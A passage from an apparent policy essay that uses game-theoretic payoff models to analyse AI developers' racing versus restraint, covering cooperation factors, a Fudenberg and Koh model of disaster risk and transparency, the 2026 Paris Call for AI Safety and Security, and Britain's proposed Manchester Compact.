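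Conclusions in this debate tend to depend largely on the payoffs writers choose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, turns the race into a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would make restraint safer. That may be right, but the higher value is a judgment about how well cooperation would work, so it can't also be evidence for that judgment.

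### Cooperation between developers

AI companies face a similar choice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, identifies five factors that help them cooperate on safety. Four correspond to payoffs in the two-bloc example. Companies cooperate more readily if mutual restraint is worth more (the 3), racing alone is worth less (the 5), a company that holds back alone loses less (the 0), and mutual racing is worse (the 1). The fifth is trust that others will cooperate.

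The payoffs of 0 and 1 don't affect whether mutual restraint is stable, but they affect how risky it is to try. Early warning can reduce that risk even when it doesn't deter anyone. If a bloc that held back alone noticed quickly and could restart its own training, it might get 1 instead of 0, and restraint would then be risk-dominant once n passed 2 instead of 3.

Some developers have described preferences that fit a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence of what the developers prefer, because an executive who planned to race regardless would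 have good reason to say the same.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose AI can get ahead of safety research. While the leading firm is ahead of it, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI can. The model then gives three outcomes:

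| Risk of disaster per year while AI is ahead of safety | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing, or both keeping pace with safety research |
| Above 10% | Both keeping pace with safety research |

If safety research moved at three quarters of AI's top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%. Shared safety research is a poor reward for restraint because nobody can take it back, but it helps here because those who show restraint give up less.

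Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in the middle range. A firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 30% a year, firms can sustain restraint at a 7% risk if progress becomes visible within about two years. At a 5.5% risk, progress has to become visible within about five months. Below 5%, no amount of transparency is enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though a government cares about more than profits.

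Transparency can also encourage waiting. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If a firm can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to let the rival go first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop at once, although even faster detection restores it. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a date for both firms to stop.

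### The Paris Call

Governments have begun to write common AI standards, but so far these mostly concern testing and reporting. On November 9, 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of results and rapid alerts about serious incidents (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training.

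Parts of a shared standard become more useful as more countries join. A developer gains more from a common test if more governments accept the result. Incident alerts also become more useful. If each member reports two serious incidents a year, a newcomer would receive 18 reports a year from nine existing members and 58 from 29. But anyone can read a public repository, so countries don't have to join to benefit from it.

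None of these benefits depends on restraint. A company could publish its test results, report its incidents and still train the most capable model it can. The Call requires developers to be able to shut a model down, but sets no common level of risk at which they must do so. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call toothless. In the two-bloc example, the Call might raise p a little, but it leaves n at zero.

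The Call could do more by changing beliefs. If governments ran the same tests and found the same dangerous behavior, they might agree on the size of d, and each would know that the others had seen the evidence. Abraham and colleagues consider such common knowledge essential for cooperation. The beliefs of the American and Chinese governments matter most, but Stanciuc reports that neither government signed, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion, and that Google and Meta did not sign either.

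The list of countries grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six on the day of the signing, and the Dutch government's list a day later had nine, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. This is not much evidence of tipping, because signing requires little of a government and the new names may have taken longer to confirm.

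### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out four aims: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

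The first aim comes closer to restraint than anything in the Paris Call, particularly because Prime Minister Andy Burnham links it to AI that improves itself without human direction. A rule against training such systems would be a real limit. But the announcement doesn't define such a rule or offer members any benefit that they would lose by breaking it. Britain is offering its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries whether or not they join. Shared testing could become more valuable as more governments relied on it, but, as with the Paris Call, a country could accept the tests and keep racing.

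Britain also plans to seek common international safeguards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This protects British companies from rules that their competitors don't face. It also means Britain won't do what the United States did with double hulls, when it closed its own market first and gave others a reason to follow.

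The G20's clear advantage over the Paris meeting is that the United States and China are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. Since neither wants to hold back alone, the Compact could include limits that take effect only once both have accepted them, with chip sales or joint computing as a reward for as long as both comply. Britain controls little of what such a reward would require, so the offer would have to come mainly from the American and Chinese governments. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
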